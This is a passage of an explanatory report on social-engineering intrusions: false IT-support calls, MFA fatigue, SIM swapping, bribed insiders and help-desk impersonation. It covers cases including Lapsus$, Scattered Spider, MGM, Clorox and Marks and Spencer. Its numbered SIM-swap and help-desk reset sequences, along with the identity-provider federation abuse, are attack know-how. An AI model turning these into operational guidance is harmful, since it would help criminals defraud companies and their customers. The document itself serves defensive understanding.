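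Larsen and colleagues found that in one case the group used a script to access and download more than a million files from a victim's Microsoft cloud storage. Some of the group's methods appeared in the logs as employees viewing files rather than downloading them, so companies that watch only for downloads might not get an alert.

#### Who gets the calls

Arctic Wolf found that callers in attacks resembling those of UNC6671 most often targeted directors, vice presidents and other executive staff. New hires like those called in 2020 may be easier to fool, but an executive's account probably gives access to more of the contracts, plans and personal records that are useful for extortion.

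UNC6671 has also changed the industries it targets. According to Google, its earlier targets were in manufacturing, property, health care and insurance, but in the summer of 2026 it focused on finance, private equity and law. Firms that handle mergers or litigation hold other people's confidential information, which gives them a strong reason to pay quietly. Arctic Wolf's list of targets is broader and includes many construction and health-care companies, perhaps because it covers a longer period or other groups using the same methods.

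In August Google published 72 of the web domains involved. Reuters searched them for addresses made to fool employees of particular companies and found that more than 200 companies had been targeted in the preceding five weeks, according to *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026). The companies included Uber, Levi Strauss and several of the largest private equity firms.

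That number measures attempts. Google believed the attackers had probably used every site to try to break in, but hadn't always succeeded. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, whose name appeared in one address, told Reuters it hadn't suffered a breach. None of the companies named in SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026) had confirmed a breach. The hedge fund Two Sigma acknowledged an attempt but had no indication of any effect on its data or systems, according to Fortune's *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* (2026).

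At least one major asset manager lost data. It disclosed in a regulatory filing that attackers had used social engineering to get into its cloud systems over four days in July. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026) reports that the attackers took names, dates of birth, contact details and Social Security numbers. Companies have little choice about disclosing this kind of theft but can keep quiet about calls they stop, so the number of failed calls may be much larger than public statements suggest.

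#### What the victims paid

Google traced 18 bitcoin wallets connected to BlackFile. They received about $10.7 million between early January and mid-May 2026. The group typically demanded between $1 million and more than $3 million at first, and often accepted 50% to 75% less. In just over half of the cases Google tracked, the final payments averaged $750,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*.

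If every payment had been $750,000, the total would equal about 14 payments. The real number could well be higher, because Larsen and colleagues had reported in May that the group often dropped its demands to the low six figures once a victim began negotiating. Google may also have missed some wallets. A group that targets dozens of organisations can make millions even if most of them refuse to pay.

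The group can intimidate victims who don't respond. It has flooded employees' mailboxes with messages and left threatening voicemails for senior executives. In severe cases it has used swatting, which means making a false emergency report to send armed police to a person's home. Yet as of May, Google hadn't seen the group publish any victim's stolen data in full.

BlackFile announced its closure on May 11, and at least one payment arrived the next day. The calls continued under the names Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. Google thinks the same people are probably behind all of these names, because they share web domains and identical fake login pages. But it says former partners may have split off, or separate groups may be renting the same phishing service.

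#### Other false IT callers

Another group, which Google tracks as UNC3753, has made the same kind of call as UNC6671. From January to May 2026, it used these calls to gain remote access to systems at dozens of US law, finance and professional-services firms, according to *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). An employee who grants remote access sees what looks like an ordinary support session, and the attacker doesn't have to defeat the login.

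False IT calls can also lead to ransomware, although Mandiant's figures suggest that phishing of any kind directly starts very few ransomware cases. In November 2026, police in Ukraine and the FBI arrested four people in a case against a ransomware gang whose members had posed as IT support. The gang had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, according to *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (Markovic, 2026). That is an average of at most about $1.4 million per company, more than ten times what Twitter's attackers made from their whole scam.

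## Repeated login prompts, stolen phone numbers and paid insiders

Some attackers need much less from an employee than a caller posing as IT staff, who has to keep her on the phone and lead her through several steps. They buy her password and send approval requests to her phone until she accepts one, have her phone number moved to their own SIM card, or pay one of her colleagues for access. In 2021 and 2022, a group calling itself Lapsus$ used all three methods against large technology and telephone companies.

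The fullest account of Lapsus$ is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, made up of government officials and private security experts, described Lapsus$ as a loose group based mainly in the UK and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022. Some were teenagers. The group ran a public Telegram channel, where it announced its thefts and asked tens of thousands of followers whom to attack next.

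The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Of the 12 targeted organisations it contacted, six took part, four declined and two didn't respond. It also studied Lapsus$ together with several similar groups, because they shared members and researchers often couldn't agree on which group had carried out an attack. Its report is therefore better evidence of how these attacks work than of how often each method succeeds.

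### One approval out of many prompts

MFA fatigue starts with a password that the attacker already has. According to Microsoft (2022), which investigated Lapsus$ and was also one of its victims, the group stole passwords with malware, bought them on criminal forums, and searched public code for credentials that programmers had left there by mistake. Sometimes the group first broke into an employee's personal accounts and looked there for a way into her work account.

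Each time the attacker enters the employee's password on the company's login page, the employee's phone shows another approval request. The attacker can repeat this for as long as the system allows, and the Board heard that attackers sometimes sent these requests late at night.

In a few cases, the attackers also posed as help-desk staff in a chat message and encouraged the employee to approve a login prompt. Such a message gives her an innocent explanation for the prompts and a way to stop them. Her earlier refusals don't protect her, because the system treats each request as new.

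Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users approve a login request on the first try when it needs only a press of a button. That is a small risk for any one employee, but an attacker with several hundred stolen passwords from the same company could expect a few immediate approvals. The figure leaves out users who refuse at first and give in later. It also doesn't cover requests where the employee must type in a number from the login screen.

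#### Uber, September 2022

The best-known case of MFA fatigue is the break-in at Uber, which published an account within days. Uber said the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one.

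The person who claimed responsibility told security researchers that he had sent prompts for more than an hour and then messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT staff. Uber's account doesn't mention the WhatsApp message, so this detail depends on his word, though it fits the Board's description of similar cases.

The attacker got from a contractor's login to several of Uber's internal tools because someone had written an administrator's credentials into a script and left it on a badly configured shared drive. He downloaded Slack messages and some information about invoices. Uber found no sign that he had got into the systems that run its apps or into customers' accounts. It shut down some of its tools, locked its code against changes and made employees log in again.

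Uber blamed someone connected with Lapsus$. At a trial in London the following summer, prosecutors told the jury that Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, had attacked the financial company Revolut, then Uber two days later, and then Rockstar Games, according to The Star's *Teen hacked Uber, Revolut and Grand Theft Auto maker, London court hears* (2023). The National Archives' *Arion Kurtaj v R* records that the judge had found him unfit to plead. The jury therefore decided only whether he had committed the acts, and found that he had.

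Kurtaj used a different story at Rockstar, where prosecutors said he and others posed as a worker who had lost or forgotten a password (Insurance Journal, 2023). They first tried a former employee's login, which failed, and then got in through a contractor's account. They stole code and video from the unreleased Grand Theft Auto game. Blocking repeated login prompts would not have protected Rockstar from this attack.

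Attackers still abuse login prompts. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over employees' accounts and copied many files from their companies' cloud storage. The group especially sought IT documents about VPNs and remote access, probably because it wanted to move from the cloud accounts into the companies' own networks. Windows Report's *Microsoft Warns Storm-2949 Is Stealing Data From Microsoft 365 And Azure* adds that the group targeted IT staff and senior managers, and abused both MFA prompts and the self-service page for resetting a forgotten password. An attacker who gets a reset approved may not need to buy a password.

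### Moving a phone number

A mobile number isn't permanently attached to a phone. The phone company keeps a record of which SIM card each number belongs to, and its staff change the record whenever a customer replaces a lost phone or buys a new one. A SIM swap abuses this routine service:

1. The attacker collects Anna's name, her number and some details of her phone account.
2. He gets the phone company's record changed so that her number belongs to his SIM card. He may deceive or bribe an employee, or use an employee's stolen login to make the change himself.
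3. Anna's phone loses its mobile service, and her calls and texts go to his phone.
4. He opens the login or account-recovery page of a service she uses and asks it to text or call her with a code.
5. He receives the code and enters it.

An attacker with a stolen phone number receives only what is sent to that number, including codes sent by text or automated call and texted links for logging in or resetting a password. Code apps and security keys aren't affected unless the service lets anyone who claims to have lost them use a text message instead.

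Microsoft found that employees often use a personal email account or phone number to recover a work account, and that Lapsus$ took over personal accounts and then used them to reset work passwords. The employer may not know that its security depends on an employee's private mailbox or phone contract.

According to the Board, Lapsus$ members hijacked the accounts of phone-company employees and contractors and used the companies' own software to take over customers' numbers, so they didn't have to persuade an employee each time. They got customers' details partly by sending false emergency requests in the name of the police. US law allows phone and internet companies to hand over customer data without a court order when someone's life is in danger, and the companies often had no reliable way to check who was asking.

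Krebs on Security (2022) published leaked chats indicating that whenever Lapsus$ lost access to one T-Mobile employee's account, its members found or bought another employee's VPN login. T-Mobile had about 75,000 employees, so the group had plenty of accounts to try. On March 19, 2022, Lapsus$ reached a powerful internal tool. During one session, a member asked another to hide the T-Mobile logo on his screen, because the first member's parents knew about the earlier SIM swapping and might recognise what was going on.

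The Board reports that Lapsus$ also tried to take over mobile accounts at one American phone company that were linked to FBI and US Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. Phone companies can therefore make numbers much harder to steal, but they are reluctant to put every customer through the same checks. Customers who have lost their identity documents, are travelling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse may urgently need a working phone.

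Phone shops were another weak point. The Board heard that attackers had installed malware on shop computers, stolen the tablets staff use to change customers' accounts, and recruited shop workers. Anna's employer can't supervise those workers, so it can only stop sending codes to phone numbers, as the Board recommended.

### Paying for access

Lapsus$ recruited insiders publicly. Microsoft reproduced one of the group's Telegram advertisements, which invited employees of certain kinds of company to sell access to their employer's network. The offer was also open to people at the target's suppliers and business partners. The Board reports that the group offered employees of some phone companies as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps.

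An insider could earn the money in two main ways. She could hand over her username and password and approve the login request on her phone, or she could install remote-access software on her work computer and let the attacker take control after she had logged in. Either could look like normal activity in the company's records.

Neither training nor security keys will stop a bribed employee, because she knows what she is doing and can log in with the key herself before handing over her computer. The employer has to limit what each employee can access and watch for unusual activity.

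Nobody has published a reliable count of how often the advertisements worked. Microsoft said it had found instances in which Lapsus$ got in through recruited employees of the companies or their suppliers, but it didn't say how many or name the companies.

#### Coinbase, 2025

A much better documented case, unrelated to Lapsus$, involved Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 the company disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of its support agents outside the United States to copy customer data. The agents could already see this data in their customer support tools, so the criminals didn't need to break in.

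The stolen data included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and account balances. It didn't include passwords, login codes or the keys that control customers' cryptocurrency. According to Coinbase, the criminals wanted a list of customers they could trick into sending their money by pretending to be Coinbase. Knowing a customer's balance and home address makes a caller sound much more convincing.

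Coinbase told Maine's attorney general that the thefts started in late December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, less than 1% of its monthly active customers. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, dismissed the agents, and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It promised to repay customers who had been tricked into sending money to the attackers, and estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million.

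Coinbase said that in the months before the demand arrived, its monitoring had caught agents looking at data without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them immediately. It didn't realise these cases belonged to a single campaign until the demand came. By then, tens of thousands of customers' details had already left the company.

### What happened at Nvidia and Microsoft

The most famous victims of Lapsus$ have explained what they lost in more detail than how the attackers got in.

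The chipmaker Nvidia discovered the break-in on February 23, 2022. Its spokesperson acknowledged that the attackers had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and were leaking it online, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data, and the Board says it released about 150 gigabytes. The release included two certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software. Other criminals later used them to make malware look like a genuine Nvidia product.

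SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* reports that attackers probably stole email addresses and passwords for more than 71,000 employees. Nvidia had fewer than 25,000 employees at the time, so the list presumably included many former employees or accounts that didn't belong to individual people.

Lapsus$ made an unusual demand of Nvidia, which had limited the ability of some of its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. The group threatened to publish confidential data unless the company removed the limit. When that didn't work, it offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million. The Board couldn't establish whether anyone bought it.

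Nvidia never publicly confirmed how the attackers got in. Prosecutors at the London trial claimed that Kurtaj and a 17-year-old had taken over the accounts of two contractors, according to Gulf News' *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on Grand Theft Auto and Uber*. This is the best public explanation, but it doesn't establish how they took over the accounts, which could have involved a bribe, a stolen password or a SIM swap. Nvidia also didn't say how long the attackers had access, and its spokesperson didn't answer when CyberScoop asked about a press report that the attack had partly shut down the company's operations for two days.

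A month later, Lapsus$ published about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. Microsoft said that the attackers had compromised a single account with limited access, and that no customer code or data was involved. Its security team was already investigating the account when the group boasted publicly about the theft. The boast led the team to act faster and cut the attackers off before they had finished.

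Microsoft didn't say how the group took over the account or how long it had access, only that the attackers' tactics matched those in its report on the group. That report covers malware, bought passwords, bribed employees, repeated login prompts, SIM swaps and calls to help desks, so the match rules out few of the ways the group could have taken over the account.

Microsoft played down the loss, saying that it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret. That is a sound way to design software, but the same report describes Lapsus$ searching its victims' code for passwords and other credentials, so the theft was harmless only if Microsoft's code contained none.

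### Okta and its support contractor

Lapsus$'s attack on Okta, an identity provider, could have been far worse, because thousands of other companies use Okta's service to log their employees in. The group reached Okta through Sykes, a contractor that provided some of its customer support. The outsourcing firm Sitel had bought Sykes in September 2021.

Sykes's support engineers used an internal Okta tool to handle customers' requests. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) explains that the engineers could see lists of a customer's users and trigger password and MFA resets, but couldn't choose the new password. To benefit from a password reset, an intruder with an engineer's access would also have needed access to the user's email account.

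The attackers had access to Sitel's systems from January 16 to 21, 2022. Late on January 20, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a support engineer's Okta account. According to Okta's timeline (2022), the engineer didn't accept the MFA prompt that followed, which kept the attacker out, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert.

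But the attacker also had remote control of an engineer's computer, owned by Sitel, that was already logged in to Okta, so he didn't need to pass a login check there. Okta compared this to a stranger using a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

It isn't clear that Lapsus$ deceived anyone to get into Sitel's network. *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a TechCrunch story, based on leaked documents, that says the group used compromised credentials. The Stack reports that Mandiant, in a leaked timeline, traced the first entry to a VPN gateway on an old Sykes network. Neither account explains where the credentials came from. The public evidence fits a password bought on a criminal forum as well as it fits social engineering, although Okta is often listed as a social-engineering victim.

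The leaked documents led to a separate dispute over a spreadsheet the attackers found on Sitel's network. Its file name suggested it held administrators' passwords exported from a password manager. Sitel denied that the file contained any passwords, according to Bournemouth University CERT's *Sitel on Okta breach*.

#### 366 customers or two

Okta's customers learned about this only on March 22, after Lapsus$ published screenshots from the engineer's computer. That morning Okta announced that its service "has not been breached". By the evening it had concluded that the attack might have affected about 2.5% of its customers, and it later gave the number as 366.

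To get that number, Okta had gone through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened during the five days. Most of that activity was ordinary support work, so 366 was the maximum and almost certainly far too high. In April Okta published the conclusions of a security firm it had hired. The attacker had controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on January 21 and had opened two customers' accounts in the support tool. He had also looked at some information in Slack and other applications, but hadn't managed to reset any passwords or MFA or change any settings.

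Lapsus$ had disputed Okta's version in March, saying the results "would be very different" if an outside company analysed the logs and published a report, according to ITPro's *Okta reveals full extent of LAPSUS$ breach as hackers announce hiatus*. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Okta sells security and Lapsus$ wanted a reputation. Two is still the more believable count of customers whose accounts the attacker opened, because 366 did not measure what the attacker did. The lower figure comes from a forensic investigation, and Okta gave the report and logs of the support tool to the customers it had first thought were affected.

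Okta handled the attack better than it communicated with its customers. It had known about the attempted takeover since January and had received a summary of Sitel's investigation on March 17, five days before the screenshots appeared. It admitted that it had made a mistake and should have pressed Sitel harder for information. The Record's *Okta apologizes for waiting two months to notify customers of Lapsus$ breach* reports that some critics doubted Okta would ever have told its customers if Lapsus$ hadn't bragged. Okta ended its contract with Sitel and decided to directly manage every device that contractors use to access its support tools.

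### Which organisations held out

The Board found that most organisations weren't prepared to prevent attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups, but that some repelled them or recovered quickly with little lasting damage.

Organisations that relied on texted codes and phone calls to verify employees' logins were the easiest to attack, and those that used security keys resisted attacks best. Asking employees to match a number when they logged in helped in some cases.

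Resilient organisations also quickly noticed strange behaviour on accounts. Expensive security software on employees' computers did little to stop social engineering, and the Board concluded that advanced products can't replace basic maintenance. A criminal who logs in with a real employee's password doesn't have to run anything the software would flag as malicious.

Patching software and other basic maintenance can limit what attackers do after they get in through deception, bribery or a bought password. The Board heard an estimate that 40% to 60% of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved weaknesses in Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The attackers generally used these weaknesses once they were inside, to turn an ordinary employee's access into an administrator's. Researchers saw no use of previously unknown flaws.

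Setting up a separate way to communicate before an attack also helped companies, because it let them work without the attackers listening. Lapsus$ members sometimes joined the online meetings where victims discussed how to remove them, and once they took over a shared screen and deleted files while the victims watched.

Outsourcing was a common weakness. Some organisations had never included their support contractors in their security risk assessments, even though the contractors could reach sensitive systems and data. Most contracts didn't clearly assign responsibility for preventing or responding to an attack. After the attacks, some companies took the work back in-house. Those that kept their contractors found it hard to check whether security had improved.

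The Board based these conclusions on interviews and documents, and it didn't publish a comparison of how many organisations with each kind of protection had been broken into. Companies that buy security keys for everyone probably also patch their servers and rehearse for emergencies, so it's hard to tell how much the keys helped by themselves. The keys would have stopped the approval that let the attacker into Uber, but they wouldn't have stopped the Coinbase agents from copying data they were allowed to see, and they might not have protected the Sitel computer that was already logged in.

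Arrests, rather than better defences, may have ended Lapsus$. Police in London arrested seven young people in March 2022, and within days the group announced that it was "back from vacation" and published more stolen data. After further arrests in Britain and Brazil that autumn, it went quiet. The FBI told the Board that it had last seen the group active in September 2022 and that the arrests had probably stopped it. The Board couldn't rule out that the remaining members had joined other groups or started again under a new name.

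## Calls to the help desk from a false employee

According to prosecutors, the attackers at Rockstar posed as a worker who had lost or forgotten a password. Reuters' *'Power, influence, notoriety'* (2023) describes similar calls, which a string of companies reported to Palo Alto Networks' response team from about the autumn of 2022. Native English speakers rang help desks, claimed to be employees who had lost their login details, and knew enough about those employees to sound convincing.

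In the reverse of the false IT call, the attacker calls the help desk and poses as an employee. He has to convince an agent whose job is to get people working again, and who has probably never met the employee. He doesn't have to win over the real employee and may never speak to her.

### How the caller gets a reset

The FBI and CISA described the usual sequence in July 2025. Suppose an attacker has chosen Anna:

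1. He finds out what she does, and so what she can probably access, from business websites and her employer's own site.
2. He adds personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial search tools.
3. He calls the help desk to learn what it requires before it will reset a password.
4. He makes more calls, to the help desk or to employees, to collect those particular answers.
5. He calls as Anna, says he has lost his phone, and answers the agent's questions.
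6. The agent resets Anna's password and moves her second factor to a device the attacker controls.
7. He logs in as Anna, and single sign-on opens her applications to him.

An agent who takes only one of these calls may hear nothing odd, since real employees also ask what they need for a reset.

The agent's questions test only what the caller knows, so Mandiant tells help desks not to rely on them. The FBI and CISA reported in their first advisory on Scattered Spider, in November 2023, that the group also collected the answers to employees' security questions. It often took over the employees' phone numbers too, which presumably let it answer if an agent called back to check.

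### Why a security key doesn't help

A security key protects an employee against a false login page, but not against an attacker who calls the help desk posing as that employee. If the caller deceives the agent, the agent cancels the employee's old proof of identity, whatever it was, and registers the attacker's phone instead. The company's server then checks the phone as strictly as it used to check the key, and the attacker passes because he has the phone.

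A spare security key in Anna's drawer doesn't protect her either if the agent resets every MFA factor registered to her account. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that in August 2023 several US companies told Okta about callers who tried to get service desks to do this to the accounts of highly privileged users.

The method fails if the agent can't reset the account, or if the company requires proof of identity that a caller can't look up. It also leaves a trace that a live relay doesn't, because Anna's own password stops working. She will probably call the help desk herself the next time she tries to log in, so the attacker has to work fast or choose an hour when she is asleep.

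#### From one administrator to every account

The callers wanted administrators' accounts because an administrator can set a company's identity provider to accept logins from a second one. Large companies sometimes need this, for instance after buying another firm. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider used an administrator's account to add its own identity provider and switch on automatic account linking. Its members could then set their provider to identify a visitor as the finance director, and the company's system would match the name to the finance director's account and let the visitor in.

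After that, the attackers didn't need to deceive anyone else. Changing passwords didn't remove them, because logging in through their own provider didn't require the company's passwords. The company had to find and delete the false provider.

By July 2025 the agencies no longer counted this among the group's current tactics, though they thought it might still be in use. They still counted deceiving the help desk, and described it in more detail in the update than they had before.

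### Scattered Spider

Some security firms use the name Scattered Spider for a loose set of people who work in similar ways. Others call them UNC3944, Octo Tempest or Muddled Libra. Reuters reported that by September 2023 the security firm CrowdStrike had tracked 52 of the group's attacks since March 2022, while Mandiant had logged more than 100 intrusions in two years. Each firm sees different victims and defines the group differently, so neither number is a full count.

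CrowdStrike judged from the group's chats with victims, and from clues in its investigations, that most members were 17 to 22 years old. Mandiant thought they came mainly from Western countries. Okta described one caller's accent as "North American, confident and clearly spoken", according to Waldman, a reporter at TechTarget. A help-desk agent who has learned to distrust stilted emails would find little to suspect in such a voice.

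The group's members study how a company is organised, including its suppliers and contractors, to find people with privileged access. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told Reuters that the attackers had clearly taken the online courses Okta offers on its own product. This preparation takes patience but no rare technical talent, and it explains why investigators who had also dealt with government hackers compared the group's discipline to theirs.

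The group has changed how it chooses victims. In 2023, according to the FBI and CISA, an attack often began with false login pages sent to many employees by email or text. The group took over the phone numbers of those who responded, picked out the most valuable targets, and only then called the help desk. By 2025, the FBI and CISA reported that the group was starting with a specific person. It also buys passwords on criminal markets or breaks into a supplier that serves several of its targets.

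### MGM, September 2023

MGM Resorts runs hotels and casinos in Las Vegas and elsewhere in the United States. Two parties have publicly described the attack on it: MGM, in its filings to investors, and ALPHV (also called BlackCat), a criminal group that rented out ransomware. *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023) reprints the group's statement in full.

ALPHV dated the break-in to Friday, September 8. By its account, the attackers gained the highest administrator rights in MGM's Okta system and its Microsoft cloud. They also had access to the servers that connect Okta to MGM's network, where they captured passwords they had been unable to crack. MGM's staff shut those servers down when they noticed, and on Sunday night they blocked all access to Okta. This locked out MGM's employees, but the attackers, if their statement is true, kept their administrator rights.

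The ransomware came last. ALPHV said it encrypted more than 100 hypervisors on September 11, a day after MGM began taking systems offline. A hypervisor runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, so encrypting 100 hypervisors can disable far more servers.

The attackers had reason to exaggerate their control because they were trying to extort money, but other evidence supports parts of their story. MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that it had shut down its systems promptly after detecting the problem, and that the shutdown had disrupted some of its properties. Reuters' *Hackers who breached casino giants MGM, Caesars also hit 3 other firms* (2023) reports Bradbury's statement that five Okta customers, including MGM and the casino company Caesars, had fallen victim to ALPHV and Scattered Spider since August. Computer Weekly took his remarks as confirmation that the attackers had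 abused Okta's service, as they claimed. The first FBI and CISA advisory, which came out two months later and doesn't mention MGM, connects Scattered Spider with ALPHV's ransomware and with the encryption of hypervisors.

Analysts told Reuters that Scattered Spider probably carried out the attack with ALPHV's software and gave ALPHV a share of any proceeds. Groups like ALPHV supply their partners with a website, a brand and a help desk. ALPHV dismissed claims that British and American teenagers were involved as rumour.

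Guests' digital room keys stopped working, as did slot machines and cash machines, and the websites of all 31 resorts went down, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing*. If ALPHV's order of events is right, much of this disruption must have come from the shutdown rather than the encryption. MGM argued that the shutdown had kept the attackers from reaching customers' bank and card details.

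MGM Resorts put the damage at about $100 million in lost earnings for September, before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent. It also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. Its rooms were 88% full that month, compared with 93% a year earlier. S&P Global's *What We've Learned About Cybersecurity Risk Following Recent Attacks* (2023) calculates that the loss was about a tenth of what MGM's US properties had earned in the third quarter of 2022. MGM expected its insurance to cover the loss.

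The thieves also took personal details of customers who had dealt with MGM before March 2019, including driving licence numbers and, for fewer of them, Social Security and passport numbers. In early 2025 MGM agreed to pay $45 million to settle customers' lawsuits over this theft and an earlier one.

#### The ten-minute call

On September 12 the account vx-underground, which collects malware samples for researchers, posted on the social network X that ALPHV had attacked MGM simply by looking up an employee on LinkedIn and calling the help desk. The post, which *MGM Resorts incident social engineering strikes again* (2023) reproduces, added that a company worth almost $34 billion "was defeated by a 10-minute conversation". Most retellings of the attack repeat this account, but MGM never confirmed it.

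News outlets widely repeated the claim that a 10-minute phone call had shut down MGM. Some were careful to attribute it to the hackers, as in Engadget's *Hackers claim it only took a 10-minute phone call to shut down*, but even that attribution may be wrong. Two days after the post that made the claim, the hacking group ALPHV said it had not previously spoken to anyone about MGM. Dissent, whose site had reported the post, asked the group whether the post's LinkedIn story was accurate and got no answer. The site then described the story as unconfirmed and possibly refuted.

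ALPHV denied having talked to anyone, but it did not deny the phone call. Its statement does not explain how the attackers first got in, and neither does MGM's October filing. A call to the help desk is still the most likely explanation. Okta had warned of such calls weeks earlier, those callers wanted the kind of administrator account that ALPHV boasted of holding, and Okta's security chief counted MGM among the customers the group had breached. The post is the only source for the claims that the call took ten minutes and that the attackers searched LinkedIn.

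Even if the figure is right, it covers only the last call. The FBI and CISA describe attackers doing research and making earlier calls, which could have taken days.

### What Caesars paid

Caesars Entertainment, one of MGM's main competitors, was attacked a few weeks earlier and disclosed more than MGM did about how the attackers got in. In a filing that September, it traced the intrusion to social engineering of an outside IT support company. The attackers copied the Caesars loyalty programme database, and Caesars reportedly paid them about $15 million. It told investors only that it had taken steps to make sure the attackers deleted the data, and that it couldn't guarantee they had.

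Caesars' casinos, hotels and betting apps kept running throughout the attack, S&P Global notes. MGM reportedly refused to pay the ransom and lost about $100 million in earnings, so refusing appears to have cost six or seven times as much as paying.

Comparing MGM with Caesars gives weaker evidence than it seems that paying a ransom prevents an outage. MGM's outage began when its own staff turned systems off, before the ransomware ran and while ALPHV was still complaining that nobody at MGM would answer its messages. A payment later that week could at best have shortened the recovery. No public evidence establishes that the attackers at Caesars could ever have stopped its casinos. Caesars paid for a promise from thieves about the data they had copied, and it can't check whether they kept that promise.

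### Clorox and the contractor that ran its help desk

The best public account of the calls comes from a lawsuit over an attack in the same summer. Clorox, which makes bleach and other household products, had paid the IT services company Cognizant to run its help desk for more than ten years. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant for $380 million. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the calls in the complaint one by one.

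Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023, a man called the help desk, posing as a Clorox employee, and asked for a new Okta password. The agent told him to connect to the company's VPN. He answered, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect", and the agent offered to provide one, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). He then said his Microsoft MFA wasn't working either, and the agent reset that too.

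He called back the same day and had the Microsoft MFA reset again. In a third call he had the Okta credentials reset a second time and got the agent to change the phone number that received the employee's codes by text. By the end he had replaced two passwords and two second factors. Clorox claims that no agent asked him any question to verify his identity.

The attacker used this account to explore the network and find an employee who worked in IT security. He called twice more and got the resets he needed for that employee's account, which had privileged access. Clorox discovered him after three hours. To remove him, it took nearly all its systems offline, stopped production and went back to processing orders by hand. Over the next six months it sold 6% less by volume. It spent $49 million on repairs and attributes the rest of the $380 million mostly to lost business.

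From January 2023, Clorox's procedure for these calls required agents to send callers to a self-service tool that verified their identity. If the tool was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the account's username and the name of the caller's manager. After a reset, the agent had to email the employee and the manager.

The fallback questions were weak, and a caller as well prepared as those the FBI and CISA describe would probably have answered them correctly. The emails might have helped more if the agent had sent them, because the real employee or the manager could have raised the alarm before the attacker moved to the second account.

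Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it had never managed Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own defences inept. Cognizant didn't dispute the recordings in its statement to reporters, but the transcripts are excerpts that Clorox's lawyers selected, and the court papers have long redactions.

Clorox and Cognizant could both be right. If the transcripts are fair, Cognizant's agents let in a man whom almost any question might have slowed down. But on Clorox's network, a few hours with two employees' accounts could lead to the shutdown of a manufacturer. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim that Cognizant had intentionally misrepresented its services but let most of the suit continue. The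 ruling didn't settle who was at fault. Clorox had meanwhile recovered $100 million from its insurers.

Many accounts list Clorox among Scattered Spider's victims. SecurityWeek points out that nobody has confirmed this, and no group has claimed the attack. Someone who had read about the method could have made the same calls.

### Marks and Spencer, 2025

Marks and Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, was attacked in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, answered questions about the attack in Parliament that July. The transcript is the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025).

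Norman told the MPs that the attackers got in on April 17 through social engineering, which he took to be a euphemism for impersonation. He called it sophisticated, explaining that the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details" rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. The entry also involved a third party, which he didn't name.

This sounds very much like a call to an outsourced help desk, though Norman never used those words. The company knows exactly how the attackers got in and has told the National Crime Agency but not the public. His word "sophisticated" deserves the same caution as Twitter's account of its own attack. Anyone making this kind of call needs at least the employee's details, so the call would have been remarkable only if the help desk had asked for something a stranger couldn't find and the caller had known it.

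Marks and Spencer noticed the intruders on April 19, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and its first crisis meeting began at ten that night. The attackers first made contact about a week after getting in. Norman thought the worst damage was done by then, because a company has to rebuild its systems after such an intrusion whether or not it pays. He declined to say whether the company had paid. He understood that two loosely connected parties were behind the attack, the people who started it and a ransomware operation called DragonForce. The FBI and CISA say DragonForce is the ransomware that Scattered Spider had most recently used.

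Like MGM, M&S turned off many of its systems to contain the attack. Its shops stayed open, but it took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). Norman estimated that the closed website lost the company about £10 million of profit a week, and put the total loss at £300 million before insurance. Six or seven weeks at that rate comes to well under £100 million, so most of the total must reflect other losses, such as those from extra work in shops and warehouses and months of slower trading while the company rebuilt.

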